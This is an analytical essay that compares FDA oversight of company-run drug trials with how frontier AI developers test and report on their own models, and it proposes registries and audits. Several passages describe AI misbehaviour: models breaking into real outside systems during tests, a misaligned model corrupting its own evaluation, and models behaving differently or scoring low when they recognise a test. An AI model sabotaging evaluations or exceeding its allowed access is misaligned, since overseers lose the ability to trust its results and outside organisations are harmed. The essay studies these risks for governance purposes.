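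An employee who cannot stop a decision can still resign. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* in Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

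Robinson's criticism is especially important because the public depends on those reports to learn how OpenAI tests its models. Giving up such a job is also good evidence of sincerity. But two resignations cannot show how widespread the concerns are. OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds at about the same time, so its leaders sometimes accepted an unwelcome test result. A survey like Boeing's, with published results and a high response rate, would be more informative than a resignation or a company's reply to one.

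The internal safety teams that companies promised under the White House accord will need more than their own names and managers to be independent. At Boeing, the unit's independence depended on who set its members' pay and whether they could contact the regulator without asking permission. The accord's minimum standards for internal controls could cover both pay and outside contact, but someone outside the company would have to be available for team members to contact.

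Outside auditors could check whether such rules work in practice. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should examine how a company makes safety decisions, with access to its governance records and staff, as well as test its models. The review of Boeing supports this, since its panel learned from interviews that some engineers still reported to their old supervisors. *Frontier AI Auditing* also warns that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. It calls for standard terms that prevent a company from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing firms.

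An older proposal, in Clark and Hadfield's *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), would give outsiders a more formal role. The paper cites the MAX crashes as showing the limits of mixing public and private regulation. It suggests that governments set the required outcomes and license private regulators, whose services AI companies would have to buy. Reviewers would then no longer work for the company under review, but the company would still choose and pay its regulator, so the government would have to watch for regulators that compete by being lenient.

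### AI models that assess their successors

AI developers also use their own models to help assess new ones. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that staff had used the model extensively to debug the software used to evaluate it and to analyse the results, partly because time was short. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could in principle influence the systems meant to measure it, though it did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6. Anthropic also runs automated audits in which Claude models try to provoke bad behaviour from a new model and then grade the conversations.

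There are good reasons to use one AI model to check another. A model can read far more transcripts than a human team could, and a test that covers thousands of situations may reveal behaviour that a smaller one would miss. Aviation engineers also use software to check other software. If they intend to rely on a tool's output without checking it, industry standards require them to qualify the tool first by showing that it does its particular job dependably. That is much easier for a program with one narrow function than for a general-purpose model whose own reliability is in question.

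A second check, like a second sensor on an aircraft, helps only if it fails independently of the first. An older model and its successor often share training data and methods, so they may share faults. If both classify a certain kind of deception as harmless, the older model will pass the newer one, and running the test 10,000 times will not reveal the fault. The sabotage threshold in Anthropic's framework covers the more serious case, in which a model deliberately corrupts the evidence.

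Developers could reduce the risk by using a grading model from another company, although models from different companies may have learned from similar data. They could have people regrade a random sample of conversations, including ones the grading model had passed. They could also train a test model to have known faults and count how many the grading model misses, which would give outsiders an error rate to examine.

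## How the FDA decides on trials run by drug companies

A drug company has no equivalent of Boeing's unit members, so FDA staff judge its trials themselves. The staff get involved years before the company applies to sell the drug.

### Permission to test on people

Suppose a company has developed a pill that might prevent heart attacks. It first tests the pill's compound on animals to look for toxic effects and estimate a safe starting dose for people. Since 2022 the law has also let companies use alternatives such as tests on human cells, and in April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out animal tests for some types of drug.

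Before a company tests a new drug in people, it must send the FDA an investigational new drug application with the animal results, a description of how it makes the drug and a plan for the first trial. It must then wait 30 days, during which FDA reviewers can impose a clinical hold, an order not to begin, if they think volunteers would face an unreasonable risk or if they have too little information to tell. If the FDA raises no objection, the trial can start. The agency can also halt a trial already running.

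An ethics board must approve the trial as well. Its members check that the risks are reasonable and that volunteers will understand what they are agreeing to. Some boards belong to hospitals and others are businesses that charge the sponsor for the review, so a board is not always fully independent.

Congress gave the FDA power over human testing after a disaster that happened partly during testing. In 1960 an American company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept asking for better evidence of safety and never approved it. But the company needed no permission to test the drug, and it had given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors to try on their patients. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe but some in the United States.

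### From the first dose to the application

| Phase | Typical participants | What the sponsor wants to learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 80 people, usually healthy | Which doses people tolerate |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Whether the drug seems to work, and at what dose |
| 3 | Several hundred to several thousand patients | Whether it works, and what harm it does |

After Phase 2, the sponsor usually meets FDA staff to discuss the Phase 3 trials, which normally include the pivotal trials that the FDA will use to decide on approval. For the heart pill, they would discuss how many patients to enrol, how long to follow them, what the comparison group should take, and whether to count only heart attacks or also strokes and deaths. The sponsor can ask the FDA to agree to the design in writing. If the FDA agrees, it can change its position only if an important new scientific problem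 emerges.

Sponsors can ignore much of the advice they get at these meetings, but they seldom have good reason to. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a drug company makes more profit from its newest drugs than from its older ones, so it expects to return to the same regulator with its next drug. A good reputation at the agency can improve the chance of approval and shorten the wait.

### The standard Congress set in 1962

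Until 1962 a sponsor had to show only that a drug was safe. That year Congress passed a law that also required "substantial evidence" that the drug worked. The law defined this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, strong enough for such experts to conclude responsibly that the drug has the effect its maker claims. A well-controlled study compares the drug with something else, such as a placebo or an existing treatment.

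Congress added a test of effectiveness partly because of what Senator Estes Kefauver had learned in years of investigating high drug prices. Witnesses told his committee that companies were promoting expensive drugs on little more than doctors' testimonials. Kefauver's bill had stalled, and the thalidomide scandal gave it the support it needed, even though thalidomide was a failure of safety rather than effectiveness.

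The FDA then had to apply the new standard to drugs it had approved since 1938 on safety alone. By 1984 it had dealt with 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them, nearly a third, ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing many of these for decades. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) includes the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's argument that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. AI Now Institute thinks this is a more useful lesson for AI than product safety alone, since developers now publish many claims about what their models can do, but outsiders can verify few of them.

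### Making a company's own trial usable

A sponsor that ran its trial however it liked could usually find something encouraging in the results. The first of several safeguards against this is to fix the main outcome in advance. By convention, a trial of a drug that does nothing has about a 2.5 percent chance of producing a favourable result on any one outcome. If the sponsor measured 20 unrelated outcomes and could choose the best afterwards, the chance that at least one looked favourable would be 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40 percent. Naming the outcome beforehand keeps the chance at about 2.5 percent.

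Randomisation prevents doctors from choosing their healthier patients for the new drug. A computer assigns it at random, so the two groups should be alike on average, even in ways nobody has thought to measure. Blinding keeps both patients and doctors from knowing who is taking what, so a hopeful doctor cannot record a borderline chest pain differently for patients on the new drug.

In large trials, a data monitoring committee of outside experts watches for harm by reviewing the unblinded results at agreed points, and it can recommend stopping the trial. The sponsor's staff stay blinded, so they are not tempted to end the trial when the results happen to look good. These safeguards limit how a sponsor can influence the result and leave records that a reviewer can check, but they do not remove all bias from sponsored trials.

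### The review

After the trials, the sponsor applies for approval and submits each patient's record along with its own summary. FDA statisticians rerun the sponsor's main analysis and then try others. For example, they might count everyone who dropped out as a treatment failure and check whether the benefit remains.

A trial of the drug sulfinpyrazone in heart-attack survivors is the classic example of a problem that reviewers could not have found from a summary of the results. The published results credited the drug with a large fall in sudden deaths. FDA reviewers went through the deaths one by one and found that the investigators had classified causes of death inconsistently and left some deaths out of the analysis, in ways that tended to favour the drug. Robert Temple and Gordon Pledger of the FDA described these findings in 1980. The FDA refused to approve the drug for heart-attack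 survivors.

The FDA also sends inspectors to hospitals and clinics to compare the submitted data with medical records, but it visits few of them. The health department's inspector general estimated in 2007 that the agency had inspected about 1 percent of trial sites over the previous several years. That figure is old and probably understates how closely the FDA checks pivotal trials, because inspectors favour the sites that enrolled the most patients. For difficult decisions, the agency can ask an advisory committee of outside experts to question both sides in public and vote, though the vote does not bind it.

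A standard review takes 10 to 12 months. The FDA then either approves the drug or sends a complete response letter, which explains why it cannot approve the drug in its present form and often suggests what would change that. FDA researchers studied 302 applications for new types of drug submitted between 2000 and 2012, and found that the agency approved half of them at the first attempt and almost three-quarters eventually.

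Drug companies pay for much of the FDA's review work. The fee for an application that includes clinical data is more than $4 million, and in recent years fees have covered roughly two-thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs. Congress has to renew the fee law by the end of September 2027. The AI Now Institute accepts that the fees keep reviews adequately staffed, but warns that companies gain leverage because the FDA has to account to them for its budget. The FDA is less financially independent than people who cite it as a model for AI tend to assume, though drug companies can't switch reviewers the way an AI company can if it chooses its own auditor.

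### One pivotal trial or two

The FDA long read the plural "investigations" in the statute as requiring two pivotal trials. Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* explains that this has not been a legal requirement since 1997, when Congress allowed approval on one trial with confirmatory evidence. In February 2026, Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then one of its most senior scientists, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial would become the default. The confirmatory evidence can come from sources such as animal models, related drugs or data from ordinary medical practice.

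They acknowledge the statistical case for two trials. If companies tested only inert substances, one trial would wrongly favour the product in 250 of 10,000 cases, while two trials would both do so in about 6 (0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625). But they argue that modern companies do not test inert substances. Researchers usually know what a drug does in the body before a pivotal trial begins. A second trial also costs $30 million to $150 million and can take years.

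How much this matters depends on how many of the drugs that reach pivotal trials work. Imagine 1,000 such drugs, half of them effective, and trials that detect an effective drug 90 percent of the time. With one trial each, the FDA would approve 450 effective drugs and about 12 useless ones. If only a tenth were effective, it would approve 90 effective drugs and about 22 useless ones, or about one useless drug in every five approved. Requiring two trials would reduce the number of useless drugs approved to fewer than one in either case, but it would also reject some effective drugs that would have passed with one trial, 45 of them in the first case. When the FDA requires only one trial, it has to rely on the confirmatory evidence to screen out the useless drugs a second trial would have caught, and the strength of that evidence will vary much more than that of a second trial.

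Prasad and Makary also reasonably argue that two badly designed trials are no better than one, and that reviewers could use the time saved to scrutinise a single design. However, a second trial protects against mistakes as well as chance, because different investigators at different hospitals are unlikely to make the same mistake. The FDA may still require two trials when a drug's mechanism is vague or the trial measured only a short-term or indirect effect.

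The FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs is a smaller change than it sounds. More than half of the 49 new medicines that came to market in 2020 had only one pivotal trial, according to BioPharma Dive. Former FDA officials were more concerned about how the agency developed and announced the policy, as Al-Faruque reported in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (2026). BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* includes a related objection that the policy seems inconsistent with recent rejections in which the FDA asked for more evidence.

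In a July statement published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), Representative Diana DeGette complained that FDA leaders had announced major policies in journal articles, press releases and even podcasts, leaving researchers unsure which were official. Makary had resigned by then. His temporary successor, Kyle Diamantas, disowned some of the journal-article policies, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*. He did so in a private letter to DeGette, and BioCentury's *FDA uses informal channel to disavow Makary’s informal policy pronouncements* (2026) noted that this was an odd way to restore formal procedure. The one-trial default was not among the reported examples, but its absence does not give enough certainty to a company planning a trial that will take years.

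### Faster reviews and published refusals

Makary also tried to shorten reviews. Under a pilot programme announced in June 2025, companies whose drugs matched national priorities, such as affordability or manufacturing in the United States, could receive a voucher for a decision in one to two months. McGovern counts 22 vouchers and 12 approvals, several of them eight months or more ahead of the usual schedule (*FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, 2026). The legal standard stayed the same, and the FDA's specialist centres kept the right to make the final decision.

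A voucher did not guarantee speed or approval. The FDA rejected at least one voucher drug, a rare-disease treatment from Disc Medicine, after four months, according to BioSpace's *Disc’s FDA Rejection Raises Questions About Commissioner’s Vouchers*. But critics suspected that companies were getting vouchers in return for meeting President Trump's demands on prices. Peter Stein, former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers" at a conference covered in RAPS's *DIA*. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the agency had shelved the programme, but the health department denies this.

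In the other experiment, the FDA began publishing its rejection letters. It had normally kept them confidential, leaving drug companies to describe them. When FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases, they found that the releases mentioned only 93 of the agency's 687 reasons for rejection, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. The FDA published more than 200 letters in July 2025 and 89 more that September, when it also promised to publish new ones as it issued them.

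The FDA paused publication of its drug rejection letters in April 2026 after a law firm, acting for an unnamed drug company, demanded more say for sponsors and better protection of confidential information. It released 14 more letters in July (Fierce Biotech, *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters*, 2026), but by November it appeared to have paused again (Liu, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, 2026). Scott Gottlieb, an earlier commissioner, had considered publishing the letters and said the obstacle was the staff time needed to redact them. AI developers have even more control over what the public learns about a failed model, because no regulator has written a rejection letter to publish.

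The FDA is also short of staff. It had more than 1,000 open jobs in November, after a mass departure in 2025, according to Bilodeau's *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (2026). On 30 November the health secretary named Sara Brenner as the latest acting commissioner, and some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of Trump's term, Gardner reported in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (2026). Reanalysing raw data takes far more specialists than reading summaries, so the staff losses threaten the FDA's reanalysis of trial data, which is the strongest part of the regime.

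### Raw data from AI evaluations

An AI developer's system card corresponds to the sponsor's summary. The equivalent of the patient records would be complete transcripts of the test runs, along with the instructions and tools the model received and the code that scored its answers. With these, a regulator's analysts could discover, for instance, that a model failed to break into a computer only because one of its tools had crashed.

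Reviewers of an AI system would also need to know about every test the developer had run. Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug trials are hard to hide because they involve hospitals, registration and outside statisticians. An AI developer can run an evaluation privately, adjust it and run it again, and may keep no detailed record of the earlier attempts. Without a duty to register important evaluations in advance, a developer could submit accurate data from only the one with the best results.

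The case for letting the company do nearly all the testing is weaker in AI than in medicine. The FDA depends on sponsors' data largely because it could not afford to repeat their trials, but many AI evaluations cost far less to repeat. Government testers already run their own evaluations on some unreleased models. A regulator with access to the model could rerun a sample of the developer's tests and add some the developer had not seen.

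### Should AI tests need permission?

The investigational application has no counterpart in AI. No American law requires a developer to get permission before testing a model, and even Kevin Hassett's FDA-style proposal covered only the release of models.

In the summer of 2026, several tests of AI models went wrong. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that they were not in a simulation and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests,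 according to CNN and The Indian Express.

A veto over release would not have prevented these break-ins or OpenAI's similar incident. The organisations affected had less protection than volunteers in a drug trial, who are told the risks and agree to them. The parallel with thalidomide is limited, because nobody has reported comparable injuries, but in both cases a company's testing affected people outside the company before any regulator had a say.

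The main argument against requiring AI developers to get permission before each evaluation is that they test constantly, often to find dangers. A 30-day wait each time would discourage work that a regulator should want. Even in medicine, officials worry about delay. *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes a government plan to speed up American trials, which are losing ground to China.

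The drug rules offer a partial answer, because a sponsor waits 30 days only once for each investigational application. It can add trials to the same application without waiting again if it sends the FDA the plans and an ethics board approves them. An AI regulator could similarly approve a developer's testing programme and require a quick independent check before the riskiest tests, such as those that give a model hacking tools. The reviewer would only have to confirm that the model could not reach the internet, not predict what it could do. That check might well have been enough in the incidents Anthropic described.

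Requiring approval before training would be harder to justify by analogy with the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether large training runs should need approval, since a thief could copy and use an unreleased AI model, whereas an abandoned drug can sit safely on a shelf. Regulators could probably detect such runs because they require enormous computing power. But a drug sponsor has animal results when it asks to begin human trials, while an AI developer has no finished model to test before training. The developer could offer only forecasts from smaller models and a description of its security. A regulator could inspect the security plan at that stage, but a decision based on the forecasts would involve a good deal of guesswork.

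## How company-run testing biases the evidence

A drug company can run a trial honestly and still mislead people through its choices of what to compare the drug with, which results to emphasise and whether to publish. Medical researchers have spent decades measuring how much these choices bias the evidence in the sponsor's favour, but similar research on AI has barely begun.

### What sponsored trials tend to find

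*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical research, provides the broadest measurement. It combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, so if 60 of every 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The evidence on harms was limited because only four papers had usable data.

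Sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, such as random assignment and follow-up, and better on blinding, so careless methods do not explain the difference. But those checks mainly cover whether researchers ran a trial properly. A company can pass them all with a trial designed around a question that favors its product. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed with their results less often than those of other studies.

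Lundh and colleagues write that sponsorship "leads to" favourable results, which goes slightly further than their evidence supports. Companies drop weak drugs early and may pay for large trials mainly when they expect to succeed, so they would have a higher success rate even without bias. But this doesn't explain why the conclusions of company-sponsored studies match their results less well.

The pattern persists in newer trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92 percent of 303 trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80 percent of 106 trials with mixed funding. Heavily cited trials are not typical, since doctors probably cite successes more than failures. By the study's count, data were available to others in five of the 409 trials.

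### Vioxx and the missing placebo

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Older painkillers can cause dangerous stomach bleeding, and Merck ran a trial called VIGOR to show that Vioxx was gentler on the stomach. The 8,076 patients, all with rheumatoid arthritis, took either Vioxx or an older drug, naproxen. Vioxx roughly halved the rate of serious stomach problems. But 0.4 percent of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent of those on naproxen.

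Either Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. A placebo group could have settled the question, but *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* points out that VIGOR did not have one. Merck had a reasonable motive for leaving it out, since people with painful arthritis need treatment. But comparing Vioxx only with naproxen left both explanations possible, and Merck's researchers chose the one that suited the company, that naproxen was preventing heart attacks.

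*How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021) shows that the journal article gave the stomach risks of Vioxx relative to naproxen, but the heart attack risk of naproxen relative to Vioxx. This made the heart risk of Vioxx less obvious, because readers saw a relative risk of 0.2 for naproxen instead of a fivefold risk for Vioxx. If naproxen explained the whole difference, it would have had to prevent four out of every five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. Shari Targum, an FDA reviewer, noted that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported this explanation.

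The FDA therefore had the objection as well as the trial results, which it received in June 2000 and put to its outside advisers the following February. In September 2001 it sent Merck a letter, quoted in BioCentury's *FDA warns Merck on Vioxx promotion* (2001), accusing the company of a promotional campaign that "minimizes the potentially serious cardiovascular findings". It did not change the label until April 2002, 22 months after it received the results, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck and Vioxx* (2004). David Graham, an FDA scientist, testified that the new label had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

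A trial comparing Vioxx with a placebo eventually settled the matter. Merck ran it with 2,586 people to test whether the drug could prevent growths in the bowel. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports 46 events caused by blood clots among those taking Vioxx and 26 in the placebo group. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

Graham's own study attributed nearly 28,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States to Vioxx. He estimated 88,000 to 139,000 using the risks seen in Merck's two trials. These numbers are extrapolations, and the FDA called him a maverick who had not followed its protocols, but even the lowest is very large. Merck later settled civil allegations that its representatives had made misleading statements about the drug's effects on the heart, according to the Justice Department.

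The published article reported the heart attacks and the FDA had the full results, so little of this depended on hidden data. Merck could maintain its explanation because nobody had run the trial that could refute it, and the FDA did not treat this uncertainty as a reason to act quickly.

### Choosing the outcome afterwards

A sponsor can also change which results it counts. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes an article on celecoxib, a drug similar to Vioxx, which reported fewer stomach ulcers than with the comparison drugs after six months. The article's authors already had the results for the full 12 months, which showed no advantage.

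Two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine show a subtler form of bias. Neither found a significant benefit by the method the company had specified. The company then published them together in one article, using a different method to account for patients who dropped out, and the combined result was significant. The separate, nonsignificant results did not appear until the fifth page of the results section. Combining the trials without changing the method would not have produced a significant result, according to *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022).

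FDA reviewers can easily catch this kind of switch because they receive the plan before the trial starts. A doctor reading the article would have to know that an earlier plan existed, find it and compare it with the article.

### Seven trials, two articles

A company seeking approval for a drug must report all its Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials to the FDA, so researchers can use the agency's files to count the trials that were never published in a journal. In 2008 Turner's team did this for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* recounts that the FDA had judged about half of them positive, and that all but one of those were published. Of the rest, only 11 percent were published in a form that agreed with the FDA's verdict. The drugs looked about a third more effective in the journals than in the complete FDA files.

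The 2022 follow-up covered 30 trials of four newer drugs. Companies had openly reported 47 percent of the negative trials, and the exaggeration had fallen to about a fifth. The exaggeration disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. Stricter rules on registering trials probably helped, but the lawsuits and bad publicity of the same period may have helped too.

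For vilazodone, one of the four drugs, the FDA knew of seven trials, two positive and five negative. Only the two positive trials appeared in journals, so a doctor who read everything published would have seen no negative results.

The FDA approved vilazodone in 2011 knowing that five of its seven trials had failed. Three of the five tested only doses below the 40 milligrams used in both successful trials, so the agency had some reason to discount them. But a regulator that sees every trial must still decide how to weigh them. If a useless drug has the usual 2.5 percent chance of succeeding in any one trial by luck, it will succeed in two trials out of two about 6 times in 10,000, but in at least two out of seven about 120 times in 10,000. Requiring two positive trials is a much weaker test if the company can run as many as it likes.

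The FDA's public files have also had gaps. When researchers requested records on six antidepressants for *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, the documents lacked the average results of nine trials in which the drug had not clearly beaten placebo. The researchers found the results of four of these trials on a company's website.

### What stays in the agency's files

Companies have considerable freedom in how they describe the FDA's refusal to approve a drug. *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (Lurie and colleagues, 2015) found that companies issued no press release after 11 of 61 rejection letters. After another 13, they issued one that mentioned none of the FDA's reasons. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one company mentioned this. Companies disclose even less when the FDA finds an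 application too deficient to review. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) found that applicants made only 16 of 103 such letters public.

Publishing the letters is a direct remedy, and the FDA has not entirely stopped doing it. Publication appeared to pause in November 2026, but by 2 December the agency had posted two letters sent that month, according to Hobbs (2026) in *Watchdog Wednesday*. One was to Summit Therapeutics, which had told investors that the FDA wanted a survival benefit that no approved treatment for the same patients had shown. Posting the letter let investors read the agency's reasons for themselves.

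Sometimes the regulator is the one that fails to disclose problems. Seife (2015), in *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration*, identified 57 published trials in which FDA inspectors had found serious violations at one or more sites. In 22 of them, the agency had cited researchers for false information. Only 3 of the 78 articles based on the 57 trials mentioned the problems. The FDA usually excludes data from such sites when it judges a drug, but it has no systematic way of telling other scientists. It decided that an entire trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban was unreliable after half of the trial's 16 site inspections received the worst grade, but the journal article did not mention this.

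Seife's figures show that the public record doctors use to choose treatments can be misleading even when the private review is strong. They do not show how common misconduct is. Only about 2 percent of the FDA's site inspections in the 2013 fiscal year ended in the worst grade, and heavy redactions kept him from identifying most of the trials named in the documents.

### Twenty attempts in private

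Repeating a whole test 20 times has the same effect as measuring 20 outcomes in one trial. Suppose a bad product passes a test 5 percent of the time by luck. If the company runs the test 20 times in private, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The company can then publish only the passing result without falsifying any numbers.

Registration makes the other 19 attempts visible. Before each test, the company records in a public register what it will test, how it will measure the result and what will count as a pass. A reader who finds one pass among 20 entries can see that luck would produce about that many. A regulator could also tighten the standard to allow for the number of attempts. If the chance of a lucky pass on each test were 0.25 percent, the chance of at least one lucky pass in 20 tests would be back to about 5 percent.

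The American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but companies were slow to use it. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance. The following year registrations rose by 73 percent in five months. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and required companies to post basic results. The government has been lax about enforcing the law, and when Turner and colleagues wrote, it had failed to collect more than $5 billion in accrued fines. The threat of not being published in good journals seems to have worked better than the fines, although many journals still publish unregistered trials.

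### What AI developers report

Nobody can yet repeat the antidepressant study for AI, because no agency holds a developer's complete results to compare with the published ones. The best evidence comes from cases where outsiders happened to see more than a developer had reported. Most of these cases date from 2025 and concern models' capabilities rather than their safety.

The closest match to the 20 private attempts involved Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that a few companies could test many model variants there in private and publish only the score they preferred. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models. The variants differed, so the top scorer may have been better as well as lucky. The site's operators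 disputed parts of the analysis and denied that the practice was unfair to companies that submitted fewer models.

When Meta launched Llama 4 that April, it advertised a second-place ranking earned by a version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked about 32nd. Meta had labeled the tuned version "experimental", but few readers could have guessed from that label how much lower the downloadable version would rank.

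Developers and outside testers can also get different results without anyone hiding anything. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved more than 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research group which created the test, measured about 10 percent for the version released the following April, which was not the model OpenAI had tested in December. OpenAI may also have allowed more computing time, and Epoch used a larger set of problems. Readers who saw only the two scores could not tell how much each of these differences contributed to the gap.

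General disclosure may have got worse in 2025. The average score in the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, in which academic researchers rate developers out of 100 on what they disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. The researchers had changed their criteria, so the drop may exaggerate any decline in disclosure.

The evidence about safety tests is mostly developers' own accounts of them. Brundage and colleagues say that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Some of them work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in more auditing, but they also know what developers let outsiders see. Developers do publish unflattering results, as Anthropic did when it described its models' break-ins during testing. Without a list of all the tests a developer ran, outsiders cannot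 tell how typical such disclosure is.

Federal testing, which is classified, has not filled the gap. The director of the National Security Agency can both set the standard and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors, because they don't depend on developers for money.

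### Registering an AI evaluation

A drug sponsor hopes for a high score. An AI developer testing for dangerous abilities usually hopes for a low one, and it is easy to get a low score by not trying very hard. Suppose a model can break into a practice computer in one attempt out of ten. A developer that makes a single attempt will see no break-in 90 percent of the time. With 10 attempts it will see none 35 percent of the time, and with 30 attempts about 4 percent. A statement that the model "did not succeed" therefore means little unless the developer also says how many attempts it made and which tools the model had. (A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which no register can fix.)

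| Route of bias | Possible form in AI testing | Remedy from medicine | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator | Setting a new model against a competitor's model on weaker settings | Agree on the comparison beforehand | Competitors release new models within weeks |
| Outcome | Reporting whichever benchmarks look best | Name the deciding tests beforehand | Testers may discover a risk nobody had named |
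| Unreported tests | Adjusting a danger test until the score falls below the threshold | Register the test and disclose every run | Runs are quick, cheap and private |
| Wording | Explaining away a bad result in the system card | Have an outside reviewer publish a separate account | Reviewers often need the developer's consent to publish |

Registration would probably help most with unreported tests, and the need for it is greater in AI than in medicine because AI tests are easier to repeat. A pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million, so 20 secret trials would cost at least $600 million, while an AI developer might repeat an automated evaluation 20 times in a day.

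A register of every test would be useless, however, because developers test their models constantly during training, and thousands of routine entries would hide the few that matter. It would make more sense to register only the evaluations that a developer uses to decide on a release under its safety framework. Each entry would fix the tools, the number of attempts, the scoring method and the threshold. Developers could run other tests without registering them, but could not present those results as the basis for a release decision. If a registered test broke halfway through, they could correct it and run it again, provided they disclosed both runs and explained the change.

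Someone would still have to check for unregistered runs, and the auditors promised under the White House accord would be obvious candidates. They could compare the register with the developer's computer logs, though a developer that controls the logs could withhold some. Brundage and colleagues rank audits by how much an auditor has to take on trust, and they think audits that can rule out serious deception by the company are not yet feasible. For now, a register would mainly stop careless or mildly self-serving selection. That would still be useful, since most of the bias measured in medicine did not require fraud.

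The journals' success suggests making registration a condition of something developers want. A government department could refuse to buy a model if its decisive tests were unregistered. States that already require a report at launch could require the report to list every test run. The AI Now Institute argues that requiring companies to keep records would also change how they work internally and give enforcement agencies something to act on later.

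### Developers' reasons for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some details of their tests private. A full account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could help someone build one. Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they were trained on the answers. Transcripts may also reveal how a company trains its models or builds its safeguards.

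These reasons justify withholding a test's contents, but not the fact that it took place. A developer could publish the date, the general subject, the number of runs and the result measured against the threshold, and deposit the rest with an auditor. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the sealed test plan, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the plan. In tests involving biological weapons, even the result might need to stay vague, though a statement that three of five registered runs crossed the threshold would give an attacker little help.

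Commercial confidentiality is a weaker reason. Drug companies raised this objection when an FDA task force proposed in 2010 to publish rejection letters, and the agency did not act on the proposal, according to Life Science Leader. The FDA now publishes such letters with the company named and trade secrets removed. Brundage and colleagues add that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms. They suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises.

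The most serious worry is that disclosure would hurt the developers who look hardest for danger. A company that runs 50 demanding tests will find more faults than one that runs five easy ones, and news coverage may not mention the difference. If registration were voluntary, careful developers might lose customers to careless ones. Requiring every frontier developer to register would reduce that risk, especially if the rule also set a minimum number of attempts for each deciding test, so that developers could not get a clean record by testing less.

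## What tests before release can show

Even a developer that registers every test and reports the results honestly has a limited number of results. If a million test runs produced no failure, failures are rare, but they can still happen daily in a product with enough users. Aircraft makers and drug companies have the same problem. Their regulators accept that testing alone cannot show a product is safe enough, so they also rely on other kinds of knowledge.

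### The rule of three

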